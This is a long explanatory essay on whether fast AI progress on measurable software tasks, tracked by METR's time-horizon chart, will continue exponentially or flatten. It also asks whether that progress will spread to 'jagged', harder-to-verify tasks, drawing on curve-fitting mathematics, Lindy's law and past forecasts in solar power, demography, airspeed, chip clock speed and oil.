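# Does fast AI progress on some tasks predict fast progress on all? Uneven capabilities and the sigmoid objection

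## What is being extrapolated, and the two objections

Large language models are AI systems that learn from a very large body of text to continue any text they are given. Their developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out longer jobs with tools. Since about 2019 these systems have become much better at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Some forecasters extrapolate this improvement and conclude that AI able to do most intellectual work is a few years away. Critics object that growth that looks exponential always flattens eventually, and that progress in programming and mathematics may be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

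Much of the argument depends on one chart, first released in March 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. The paper behind it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), estimates how long a software task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would take. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It concluded that, if the results carry over to real software work, AI will be able within five years to automate many software tasks that now take a person a month.

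Readers have gone further. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a stream of posts by researchers, engineers and businesspeople in which the message, open or implied, is that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the chart, credits it with convincing many people of AI's "overall exponential advance". Written out, their reasoning runs as follows:

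1. On the tasks that researchers measure, AI capability has grown exponentially.
2. That growth will continue.
3. It will extend to tasks that nobody has measured.
4. So AI with general capability will arrive soon.

Only the opening statement reports measurements. The forecast also assumes that the growth will last and that it will spread to other tasks. The sigmoid objection, named after the S-shaped curve, is that the growth may not last, and the jaggedness objection, named after the uneven edge of what AI can do, is that it may not spread. Either objection could be right without the other. Programming ability could keep doubling for a decade while AI stayed mediocre at negotiating. Or AI could improve evenly at everything and then stall on every task at once, well short of human level.

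People who expect fast progress to spread to other tasks give two reasons. The first is the track record. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, grants that people still do some mental tasks better than machines, but holds that these advantages "tend to disappear almost as quickly as we can identify them". The second reason is that AI could improve itself by doing AI research. According to this argument, which Reed (2026) describes and disputes in *The Goodhart Singularity*, each generation of models will be better at building its successor, so superintelligence in every domain should follow soon after AI research is automated. AI would only need to be good at AI research at first, because it could then fix its other weaknesses.

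The two objections are logically separate, but the problem behind one could cause the other. If progress depends on automated research, and research needs skills that AI lacks, then uneven capabilities could also make progress level off. The evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development has the same limit as the other evidence, which is that it mainly covers tasks that are easy to measure. METR spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, qualifies this with "at least on the kinds of tasks that we can easily measure".

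### Exponential and sigmoid growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, then flattens towards a ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the total number of cases in an epidemic as an example. Early on, each patient infects several others. Later, fewer people are left to infect, and the total levels off. A sigmoid grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling in the logistic curve, the standard form of sigmoid.

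The table compares an exponential that doubles each period with a logistic curve that starts at the same value, grows at nearly the same rate at first, and levels off at 100.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 24 | 39 | 56 | 72 | 84 | 91 |

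The rows are hard to tell apart for the first three periods. By period 6 the sigmoid has fallen well behind, but its largest gain, 17 units, comes between periods 6 and 7, as it passes its inflection point at 50. An observer would see record progress in every period up to that point.

A percentage score on a test cannot exceed 100, so a rising score must eventually flatten, whatever happens to the underlying ability. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives this as METR's reason for devising a measure with no upper limit.

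### The time horizon

That measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing financial trades. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest, ran each model about eight times on each task, and counted every run as a success or a failure. They then fitted, for each model, the curve

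p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ, defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. This σ is itself a sigmoid, but it describes how success varies with task length and has no bearing on whether progress over time will flatten.

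With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). If a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 1, its chance of success on a 15-minute task (t/h = 1/4) is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. On a four-hour task (t/h = 4), the chance is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A β of 1 is realistic because it makes the 80% horizon four times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter. At a factor of six, β is about 0.77 and the two chances become roughly 75% and 25%.

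So a model with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted with an hour's work, but it can succeed at some longer tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. If the horizon doubles to two hours and β stays at 1, success on the four-hour task rises from 20% to 33%.

An hour on the chart is also closer to an hour of work for a competent newcomer than for somebody who knows the job. When METR tried models on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times.

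Every task in the 2025 suite had automatic scoring, so all of them were verifiable tasks, meaning that a machine can check the results quickly and cheaply. Judgment tasks, such as choosing a research direction, have no clear, fast check, so experts must assess the results. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a researcher at the policy centre CSET, gives more everyday examples, including event planning and arranging children's summer camps. The distinction matters especially for language models because developers can train them much more easily on problems with automatic marking. A chart built only from verifiable tasks can support the claim that growth on such tasks will last, but it gives no direct evidence that the growth extends to judgment tasks.

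### Where "jagged" comes from

The observation that AI capabilities are uneven is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that some high-level reasoning was easy for machines and basic perception was hard. The term "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it.

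About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in inventing and launching a new shoe. The researchers expected GPT-4 to handle these tasks well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher in quality. The other consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed this case so that the figures looked sufficient, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. On this task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those without it.

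Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two results a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The paper did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), and it tested a model that is now several generations old. The researchers also chose the task that produced the 19-point loss because they expected AI to fail at it. The result therefore shows the harm of relying on AI for the wrong task, but not how common such tasks are.

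The phrase "jagged intelligence" came a year later. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used it for models that solve complex mathematical problems but wrongly answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits him with coining the phrase. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, reprints the exchange that followed. Within three minutes Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultants study, pointed Karpathy to that earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

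Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities across tasks, compared with a human's. People are uneven too, so in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human ones. They propose an index that takes the model's distance from the human average on each task, in units of the human standard deviation, caps extreme values, and then computes the standard deviation of those distances across tasks. A model scores zero if it is above people by the same distance on every task, or below them by the same distance on every task.

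Morris and colleagues' worked example uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on the competition and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the average, and the index fell to 0.91. They offer the two tasks only as an illustration. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) instead sees the gap growing, because the best performance keeps rising while the worst remains well below human level. Both could be right, because models tend to catch up on the old weak spots in a fixed list of tasks, while a critic who can choose any task can keep finding new ones.

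A current example is METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which extended the suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

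These results establish a gap in level, but the forecast depends more on how fast the gap closes. Suppose that a model's horizon on some kind of judgment task is a hundredth of its horizon in programming, a gap of a little under seven doublings. If both horizons double every seven months, judgment trails programming by about four years and general capability arrives late. If the horizon for judgment doubles more slowly, the lag grows every year. In METR's 2025 data, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as novel ones or ones in a changing environment, than on other tasks of the same length, but improved on them at a similar pace. This is only weak evidence about judgment tasks, because the messier tasks were also scored automatically.

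### Who argues what

METR's researchers report exponential growth on their tasks and warn that real work may differ. Ge and colleagues fit a sigmoid to METR's data and place its inflection point in June 2025, which has already passed, though they also consider continued exponential growth plausible. Alexander replies that growth must slow eventually but not necessarily now, and that anyone who predicts a slowdown soon should explain what will cause it.

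Toner accepts that AI will keep improving, perhaps until it surpasses people at most things, but argues that it may stay very uneven on the way. Her talk is about how widely the trend applies across tasks, so it does not contradict Alexander's essay, which defends the view that the trend will continue. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress has accelerated, but similarly cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify as it has in programming and mathematics.

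In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research work. He bases this on figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolation from the benchmarks would suggest tasks more than thirty times as long.

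## What early data can show about where growth stops

Ge and colleagues' date for the inflection point depends on their estimate of a ceiling that no model has reached. Estimating a ceiling from below is hard, and the equation of the logistic curve shows why:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Here x is the quantity that is growing, such as the number of people infected with a disease, and dx/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant K is the ceiling, and r is the early growth rate, when x is tiny compared with K. If the right-hand side were only rx, growth would be exponential, because every patient would keep infecting others at the same rate. The bracket is the damping term, which slows growth as x rises. In a town of K people who mix at random, 1 − x/K is the share who are still healthy. When half the town has the disease, half of the people a patient meets already have it, so each patient infects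 others at half the early rate.

At any level x, then, growth in percentage terms runs at the fraction 1 − x/K of its early rate.

### A ceiling of 200 hours or of 20,000

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed a longest horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose the true figure is 16 hours and horizons follow a logistic curve. The growth rate would now be 92% of its early value if the ceiling were 200 hours, and 99.9% if it were 20,000 hours. If the horizon initially doubled every 120 days, the doubling time would now be 130 days under the lower ceiling and still about 120 under the higher one.

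The table shows both curves in hours, assuming they had the same early growth rate and are both at 16 hours today. Time is measured in units of the early doubling time.

| Doubling times from today | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 200 hours | 1.08 | 4.26 | 16 | 52 | 116 | 170 |
| Ceiling of 20,000 hours | 1.00 | 4.00 | 16 | 64 | 253 | 975 |

The curves never differ by more than 9% in the past, however far back the record goes, even though their futures are very different. METR's interval for the 16-hour estimate runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Under the 200-hour ceiling, growth would still be at 96% of its early rate if the true horizon were 8.5 hours, and at 73% if it were 55 hours. Uncertainty about this one model's horizon therefore has a larger effect on that percentage than a hundredfold change in the ceiling.

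A slowdown of 8%, such as a doubling time that rises from 120 to 130 days, would be hard to detect in these data. Many measurements together fix a trend better than one does, and an error that affects every model alike hardly changes the growth rate, but the estimated doubling time still varies by much more than 8% with the period measured. After METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the estimate was about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered some recent horizons by up to a fifth.

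Data of this quality could still reveal a ceiling just above the present level. If the ceiling were 20 hours, the doubling time would already be five times as long as it was early on. But a ceiling of 200 hours would fit the data about as well as one of 20,000, or no ceiling at all.

### Why curve fitting does not find the ceiling

Early on, a logistic curve is almost exactly K·e^(r(t − c)), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, t is time and c is the date of the inflection point. Doubling K and moving c later by one doubling time gives the same early curve, so early data can determine K and c only in combination. In the example, the inflection point is 3.5 doublings away with the low ceiling and 10.3 with the high one. At four months per doubling, that means 14 months or nearly three and a half years. At this rate, a hundredfold uncertainty about the ceiling produces only a little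 over two years of uncertainty about the date.

The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* tests curve fitting on simulated data from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, plus some random error. These conditions should have favoured the method, but the fitting software found no solution when given 16 points from well before the inflection point, or when the points ran up to it. When the data reached 88% of the ceiling, the software found a solution, but its estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 over repeated trials. When the data reached 95%, the estimates ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

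The test is a little harsh, because the random error (a standard deviation of 0.05) is large compared with the earliest values, which start below 0.01. Still, even with 10,000 early points and a different statistical method, a reader recovered the growth rate well but could not determine the ceiling.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows that measurements from the early and middle part of a logistic curve give tighter estimates of the growth rate and starting size than the same number of measurements spread over the whole curve. But they leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. According to *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), sigmoids often fit past data very well, but their forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

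METR has seen no sign of slowing in its own results. It fits an exponential to them partly because, with only the left side of a sigmoid to fit, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

All these results assume that the slowdown has the logistic form. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* drops that assumption and replaces x/K with other functions that are small at first and reach 1 at the ceiling. Some slow growth earlier than the logistic curve does, some slow it later, and one has no effect until it sets in suddenly. The resulting curves look alike at first but end far apart. In the sudden case, even perfect early measurements would show nothing about the ceiling. Sales of a new gadget may behave like this if enthusiasts buy it first and everybody else decides for different reasons. Limits on electricity could likewise have little effect on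 AI until supply ran short.

Sometimes we can work out a limit on growth from outside knowledge. An epidemic, for example, can't infect more people than there are. If each patient infects three others at first and the population mixes evenly, new infections start to fall once two-thirds of people are immune. A doctor can work that out while cases are still rising exponentially. Nobody has a comparable figure for the longest task that AI could complete.

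### The case for a local exponential

In September 2025, participants in an internet forum debated whether a sigmoid fit is ever more useful than a local exponential, which is an exponential meant to hold only for the near future. The person who started the thread argued that exponential models of growth are always wrong, because no growth lasts forever, and that charts showing no end to growth encourage people to expect none. In that person's view, a guessed ceiling might be very inaccurate, but readers could at least see it and dispute it.

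Opponents of the sigmoid objection replied that every model is an approximation. A physicist calculating where a baseball will land treats gravity as constant, although it weakens with height. Placing the top of an S-curve requires a number that the data do not contain, and people tend to choose it so that the present falls halfway up the curve. One opponent had himself bet $250, against the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, that the length of tasks AI can do would grow more slowly than an exponential. He based the bet on specific reasons to expect a slowdown, not on a fitted sigmoid.

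The participant who made the baseball comparison later pointed out a weakness in it. Gravity pulls the ball back to where the approximation works, whereas exponential growth soon carries a quantity beyond the range where the approximation can be trusted. In the example with a 200-hour ceiling, a plain exponential from today overshoots by 8% after one doubling time and by 120% after four. The exponential is therefore a good local approximation for only a doubling or two, which at recent speeds is less than a year. That is long enough to predict the next few models. Anyone forecasting 2030 also has to judge where the ceiling is, even if only that it is far away, and has to base that judgment on something other than the curve.

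### Scores that cannot pass 100%

A percentage score traces an S-curve by construction. On a test made up entirely of four-hour tasks, the success formula from METR's method, with β equal to 1, gives a model with a horizon of h hours a score of h/(h + 4). If the horizon keeps doubling without limit, the score still levels off as it approaches 100%.

| Horizon (hours) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
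|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 6 | 11 | 20 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 80 | 89 | 94 |

The scores follow a logistic curve exactly, although the horizon behind them grows exponentially. The horizon's last doubling adds five points to the score, compared with 17 for the doubling from two hours to four. The scores level off because the test runs out of tasks that are hard for the model, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that progress was ending. A score that stayed at 60% through several generations of models would be better evidence of a limit, provided the questions they still got wrong were sound.

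A time horizon has no upper limit of this kind, but researchers need long tasks to measure a long horizon. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. On such a suite, measured horizons could level off even while the models kept improving.

### Successive S-curves

Even a real ceiling may apply to only one technology, not the whole field. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which he says was built up by three or four generations of engine, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each type until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

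A series of technologies that each level off can look exponential in total. Suppose a new technology matures every five years and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. The best performance available then goes from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 at five-year intervals, doubling about every 18 months. This growth continues only if new technologies keep arriving on schedule and each multiplies performance by about the same factor. If each technology instead added a fixed amount, performance would go from 10 to 20 to 30 to 40, growing linearly. If each still raised the ceiling tenfold but took ten years to arrive, performance would double every three years.

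AI progress as a whole can continue after one method of improving AI levels off. Developers got much of the early progress in language models by training larger models on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Gains from the newer method could hide a slowdown in the older one.

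The same reasoning makes continued growth harder to guarantee, because that growth depends on inventions nobody has made yet. Alexander writes that researchers keep finding new ways to produce training data when the old sources run short, but he concedes that he doesn't know how long they can continue.

### Lindy's law as a default

Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default for forecasters who know neither the ceiling nor the next invention. It holds that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He uses the example of a geyser. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an astonishing coincidence. By the same logic, the median wait before an unexplained trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed. Alexander dates the AI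 trend from 2019, so he expects it to continue for about another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. He would prefer a forecast from somebody who understood the process, and offers the rule for people who distrust all such forecasts.

The 22% comes from a rule devised by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Caves (2000) explains and disputes it in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend, now seven years old, ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in all, so today falls in the last two-ninths of its life. The probability that a random moment falls there is 2/9, or 22%. In general, the probability that a trend of age a lasts at least b more years is a/(a + b).

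Gott thought of the rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He gave it an even chance of standing for between two years and eight months and 24 years more, and it fell 20 years later. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports a larger trial. Of 44 Broadway plays running when Gott published his method, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95% confidence range. But that range is very wide, with the remaining time running from one thirty-ninth of the present age to 39 times the present age. For a seven-year AI trend, that is about two months to 273 years.

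The 22% is also very sensitive to the start date. A trend that began with the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, was 2.2 years old in early December 2026, which gave it about a 47% chance of ending within two years. Alexander counts from the last change of shape, which favours a late start. METR's doubling times suggest that growth sped up around the beginning of 2024, and counting from then gives 41%. The rule also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so part of that probability covers a further acceleration.

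The overall trend may combine several trends of different ages. Suppose progress needs both a seven-year-old trend in model size and a 2.2-year-old trend in reasoning training, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one breaks within two years is then 59%, though a newer method could replace the one that breaks.

The phrase "on average" is also ambiguous, and Ord shows that the rule has two incompatible versions. If the median remaining life always equals the present age, t₀, the chance of surviving to a total age t is t₀/t. This Pareto distribution, with exponent 1, gives the 22% chance of an end within two years. But its tail is so long that its mean is infinite, so the average remaining life cannot be seven years. If instead the mean remaining life always equals the present age, the exponent is 2. The chance of an end within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and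 the median remaining life is 2.9 years.

Caves objects that observing something at a random moment doesn't justify a forecast of how long it will last unless the forecaster already has beliefs about how long such things last. Gott's rule follows from the belief that every order of magnitude of duration is equally likely, and anyone who knows more should predict differently. For a woman at her fiftieth birthday party, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful for AI. People began asking how long the trend would last because growth had become spectacular, and on a sigmoid the largest absolute gains come around the inflection point.

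Ord offers a better justification for the rule. Suppose that a trend has a fixed chance of breaking each year and that nobody knows what the chance is. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low, so its expected remaining life grows even though its actual chance of breaking hasn't changed. The same can hold if the risk rises with age, as long as it doesn't rise too fast. If the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life, Ord calculates that the Lindy effect disappears. Growth that depends on ever larger spending probably becomes riskier with age, because each doubling brings it nearer to the limit of what the economy can pay for.

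## How past forecasts of flattening growth turned out

Forecasters have often predicted that growth was about to level off. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists three cases in which he thinks they predicted this too early: the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, forecasts of solar power, and United Nations projections of birth rates. The solar and birth-rate forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened.

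### Solar power

The solar forecasts that Alexander attributes to a "World Energy Organization" actually come from the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted the forecasts from successive editions against the solar capacity the world added each year. Koomey notes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the new data, then drew a roughly flat line from there.

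In 2018, the International Energy Agency's (IEA) main scenario had yearly solar additions falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world was adding about 100 GW a year in 2018. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that yearly additions were nearing 600 GW by 2025.

The International Energy Agency says its scenarios are not forecasts, according to a critic's paraphrase in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). The main scenario showed what would happen if governments kept renewing their existing policies. Koomey replies that if those policies had produced the past growth, keeping them should have produced more. He adds that the cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of the total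 ever made. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would have increased world capacity about fivefold from roughly 500 GW in 2018, making panels 40–50% cheaper. Yet in the projection, yearly sales did not grow again until after 2035.

The agency also had to raise its medium-term outlooks, which it does call forecasts. In May 2021 its forecast of that year's wind and solar additions was nearly 40% higher than the one from a year before, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*. A study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine describes, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for renewable energy, especially solar, were far too low.

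But extrapolating past growth would have overestimated solar additions. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated that solar energy use had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Yearly additions rose from 100 to 600 GW in the seven years to 2025, which is growth of about 29% a year. At 42.5%, they would have reached about 1,200 GW. Growth slowed, though far less than the agency projected, so Alexander's claim that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year is also wrong.

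The 2025 *Outlook* again projects roughly flat annual solar additions, at the new level. In its scenarios, the world adds an average of 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

### Birth rates

The fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life. Alexander complains that the UN keeps predicting that the fall in fertility will slow in places where it has been steady. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares UN projections since 2010 with the outcomes and finds that they match badly. However, it mainly looks at the countries where fertility fell most steeply between 2010 and 2019, where a forecast of a slower fall was most likely to fail.

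South Korea's statistics office made the opposite mistake by abandoning a nearly correct forecast of when fertility would stop falling. In 2021 it forecast that the fertility rate would reach its lowest point, 0.70, in 2024 and then recover. In 2023, with the rate still falling, it moved the low to 0.65 in 2025, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. The rate stopped falling that year, at 0.72, and rose to 0.75 in 2024.

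Whether demographers expect flattening too early or too late also depends on what they plot. When fertility falls further than they expect, population grows more slowly than they expect, so the fertility decline flattens later than forecast while population growth flattens earlier. Keilman (1998) cites earlier research showing that UN projections overestimated growth in developing countries after 1960, largely because China's population growth slowed so quickly. The National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) reports that UN and World Bank forecasts of national populations in 2000 were on average 8% too high when made in 1972 and 2% too high when made in 1994.

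### Growth that did stop

The official airspeed record was 975 km/h in November 1945. An American SR-71 spy plane raised it to 3,530 km/h in July 1976, which matches Alexander's figure of about 3,500. Another 31 years at the same growth rate would have taken it to about 12,800 km/h by 2007, but the 1976 record still stands. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had exceeded 7,200 km/h in 1967. Governments stopped paying for faster jets, which nobody could have predicted by fitting a curve to past speeds.

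Growth in processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second, stopped more abruptly. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, doubling about every two years. Twenty more years at that pace would have brought them to nearly 4,000 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest chip in 2024 ran at 6.2. The obstacle was heat. Engineers had kept the heat from each square millimetre under control by lowering the voltage as they shrank transistors, until they could lower it no further without too much current leaking. Intel's Pat Gelsinger had warned in 2001 that chips were on course to run as hot, for their size, as a nuclear reactor. He could foresee the limit while speeds were still rising exponentially because he understood its cause.

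### Oil and Moore's law

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast when American oil production would peak. He assumed yearly output would follow a bell-shaped curve, so the total extracted would follow a sigmoid, and he took the ceiling from estimates of how much oil was in the ground. A ceiling of 150 billion barrels gave a peak in about 1965. Raising it by a third, to 200 billion, delayed the peak only until about 1970, because production was growing so fast.

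US oil output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. Production passed its old record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert's forecast held for almost four decades, until a new technique let companies extract oil he hadn't counted in his ceiling.

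Moore's law outlasted many forecasts of its end. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. In 2015, decades after people began to say the doubling was over, Intel acknowledged that it had slowed, with the latest generations of chips taking closer to two and a half years each.

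### Tests on many technologies

Alexander chose cases in which the forecasters erred in the same direction, and a critic could cite airspeed and clock speed as counterexamples. To find out how often extrapolation fails, researchers need a large sample of cases that they did not choose for their outcomes. They test extrapolation by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available up to some past year and comparing the forecasts with what happened afterward.

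*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for the unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It compared six rules, including a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law did best, but only slightly, because production usually grew exponentially, in which case the two rules make the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules' errors usually had the same direction and similar size.

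The errors grew quickly the further ahead the forecast was. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond worked out why errors grow in this way. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the steady part from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

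(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which makes the forecast more wrong each year. The two terms are equal when τ = m, and in longer forecasts the trend error matters more than future shocks. With five yearly changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times the normal yearly fluctuation when forecasting one year ahead, and 14 times when forecasting 20 years ahead. Real errors were larger because shocks in neighbouring years tended to be in the same direction. Once the researchers allowed for that, the formula described the errors well.

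In a test of 6,391 forecasts of technology costs, costs showed no significant tendency to fall faster or slower than forecast up to 11 years ahead. Further out, in forecasts reaching up to 20 years, costs fell more slowly than the trend implied. The sigmoid objection would predict this slowdown, but few technologies had enough data to check it.

But the sample favours extrapolation, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. Unit costs may also be easier to extrapolate than output. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production departs from exponential trends more systematically than unit cost does, and they point out that a forecast for nuclear power based on its output up to 1980 would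 have been far too optimistic.

These error rates don't carry over directly to AI. A price in dollars per watt of solar capacity means much the same thing from year to year, but a time horizon depends on which tasks the researchers chose and whom they timed. Doubling from one hour to two isn't necessarily the same kind of step as doubling from 16 to 32.

### Exponential against S-shaped forecasts

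Nagy and colleagues did not test any sigmoids. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compared sigmoids directly with other rules in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, using 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, displays, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They measured performance, such as light per watt or pixels per square inch, and held back the last five years of data to test the forecasts. They also tested a forecast of no further progress and their own model, in which performance stays flat and then jumps.

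The table gives the median error across technologies on a logarithmic scale. An error of 0.45 means the forecast is off by a factor of about 1.6, and 0.27 means a factor of about 1.3. The models in the last column also used facts such as when each technology was introduced and how many rivals it had.

| Forecasting rule | Past performance only | With other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
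| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No further progress | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Flat periods and jumps | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The logistic curve clearly beat the exponential when forecasts used only past performance, but the gap vanished once the models had the other facts. Its win is also less impressive because assuming no progress did slightly better. Many of these products barely improved over five years, so any rule that forecast little growth would score well. The sample includes the incandescent bulb, sold since 1879, which went almost 20 years on average between improvements. Farmer and Lafond had removed technologies without clear progress, which helps explain why extrapolation did better in their study.

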